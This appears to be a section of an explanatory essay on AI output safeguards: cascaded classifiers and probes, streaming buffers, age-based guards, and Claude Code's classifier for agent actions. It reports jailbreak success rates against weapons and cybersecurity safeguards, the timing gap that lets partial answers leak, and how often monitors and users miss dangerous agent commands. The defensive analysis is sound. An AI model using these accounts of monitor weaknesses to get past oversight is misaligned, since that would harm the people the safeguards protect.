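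A check that runs too late to stop one answer can still help a service decide how to handle the next one. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation just after it responds. The assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more tokens. On Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false alarm rate. Anthropic uses it to find misuse, but a service could also use such a score to choose the buffer for the user's next request.

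Varying the buffer makes only a small group of users wait, but many of them will be doing legitimate work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Extra buffering is a milder response to an uncertain alarm than a block. A biologist whose prompt looks suspicious waits five seconds and then gets the answer if it passes the final check.

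### Cheap checks before expensive ones

Pausing works well only if the first check uses little enough compute to run on everything and the second is seldom needed. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to a 2001 object-detection system in which a layer that needed little compute quickly rejected most of the negatives.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of Anthropic's weapons safeguards. Each weakness in the table is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

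| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Weaknesses per million attack queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

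The probe accounts for most of the final saving in computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system requires about 1% extra computing, compared with 23.7% for the company's original classifiers.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in its first published system to 0.05% in the final one. Against the first row of the table, the drop is about a third, and both of the middle systems refused less often than the final one. Attackers found one weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and five in 569,000 on the one before it. That is too few weaknesses to say with confidence that the final system is more robust.

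The cascade clearly reduces interruptions. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05%, so about 109 of every 110 escalations did not lead to a flag. In 10 million exchanges, a service that refused whenever the probe fired would refuse 550,000, while the cascade would refuse 5,000.

These results don't measure how much of an answer an attacker would see before the classifier flagged it. In tests on about 7,000 recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point while the model was writing, even on the last line. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed. The timing wouldn't matter with full buffering, but in a stream with a short window, a late alarm could leave the attacker with most of the answer.

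An operator also has to decide when to escalate from a check that takes little computation (the probe) to one that takes more (the expert). A common rule is to call the expert whenever the probe's score is inconclusive. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) argues that some of these calls waste computation, and that replacing the probe's score with the expert's can even make the result less safe. Its method lets an operator guarantee either a limit on expert calls or a level of safety, and then optimizes the other. If each expert call pauses a stream, limiting the calls also limits how many readers wait.

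### Choosing a design for each use

For general chat, where most readers are cooperative, a short window with retraction is usually the best choice. Full buffering would make everyone wait to prevent a small number of partial leaks, most of them fragments that do limited damage. Topics where a single sentence can do serious harm, such as medication doses, justify a longer window.

A service for children has stronger reasons to buffer the full answer. A disturbing description can harm a child in a sentence or two, so even 23 tokens matter, and the model can't be relied on to avoid such descriptions. On OpenAI's deliberately hard test prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided disallowed gore 70.8% of the time, down from 80% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI adds further restrictions on gore and sexual content for users it believes are under 18, and reports that the later GPT-6 Astra keeps to age-appropriate limits more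 consistently. Short answers keep the wait short. At 80 tokens a second, a 150-token answer takes 1.9 seconds.

A children's service also needs a stricter guard. *FlexGuard* (2026) addresses the problem that existing guards did much worse when the required strictness changed. Its guard scores each text's risk from 0 to 100, so a school and an adult chat service can use the same model with different thresholds. A low threshold will flag more harmless answers, but full buffering makes those mistakes less disruptive because the service can substitute another reply before the child sees any of the first.

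Retraction offers almost no protection against dangerous technical instructions, because the person asking may well be recording the answer. The service should hold the full answer whenever the prompt or the model's activations suggest such a topic, and release it only after the slower check. Few conversations touch these topics, so few readers would have to wait. A window alone would stop most such answers early, but each of the 10% caught late could reveal most of a procedure, and an attacker can keep trying until one does.

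Holding the answer doesn't help if the attack also fools the guard. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found ways around GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected to find more like them. An answer that passes the final check goes out complete under all four designs, so for this use a better guard would help more than a longer buffer.

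An agent's tool calls should always wait for a verdict if their effects are hard to undo. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system for its coding agent that varies the check with the action. The agent can read files and make edits inside the project without waiting, since the user can review and reverse the edits. Most other actions, such as running shell commands, wait for a classifier. It starts with a quick yes-or-no check, and if that flags the action, the same model reasons through the case before deciding.

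| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed, real cases | Dangerous actions missed, artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check reviews only what the quick one has flagged. It can overturn an alarm but can't raise a new one, so it removes false alarms but increases misses. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 real cases, about nine of which were missed, so the true rate could be quite different. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff to keep long tasks running, and it recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

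A false alarm does little harm here, because the agent receives the refusal with a reason and usually finds another way to do the task. A person steps in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A reader whose answer disappears halfway cannot recover as easily, so agents can tolerate a more cautious guard than readers can.

Users who are asked to approve each action may miss most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among routine approval requests. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. OpenAI's monitor for Astra can also pause a task and ask the user to review the action, though in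 the API the task stops instead. People may look more carefully at a rare warning than at the fiftieth routine request, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test that.
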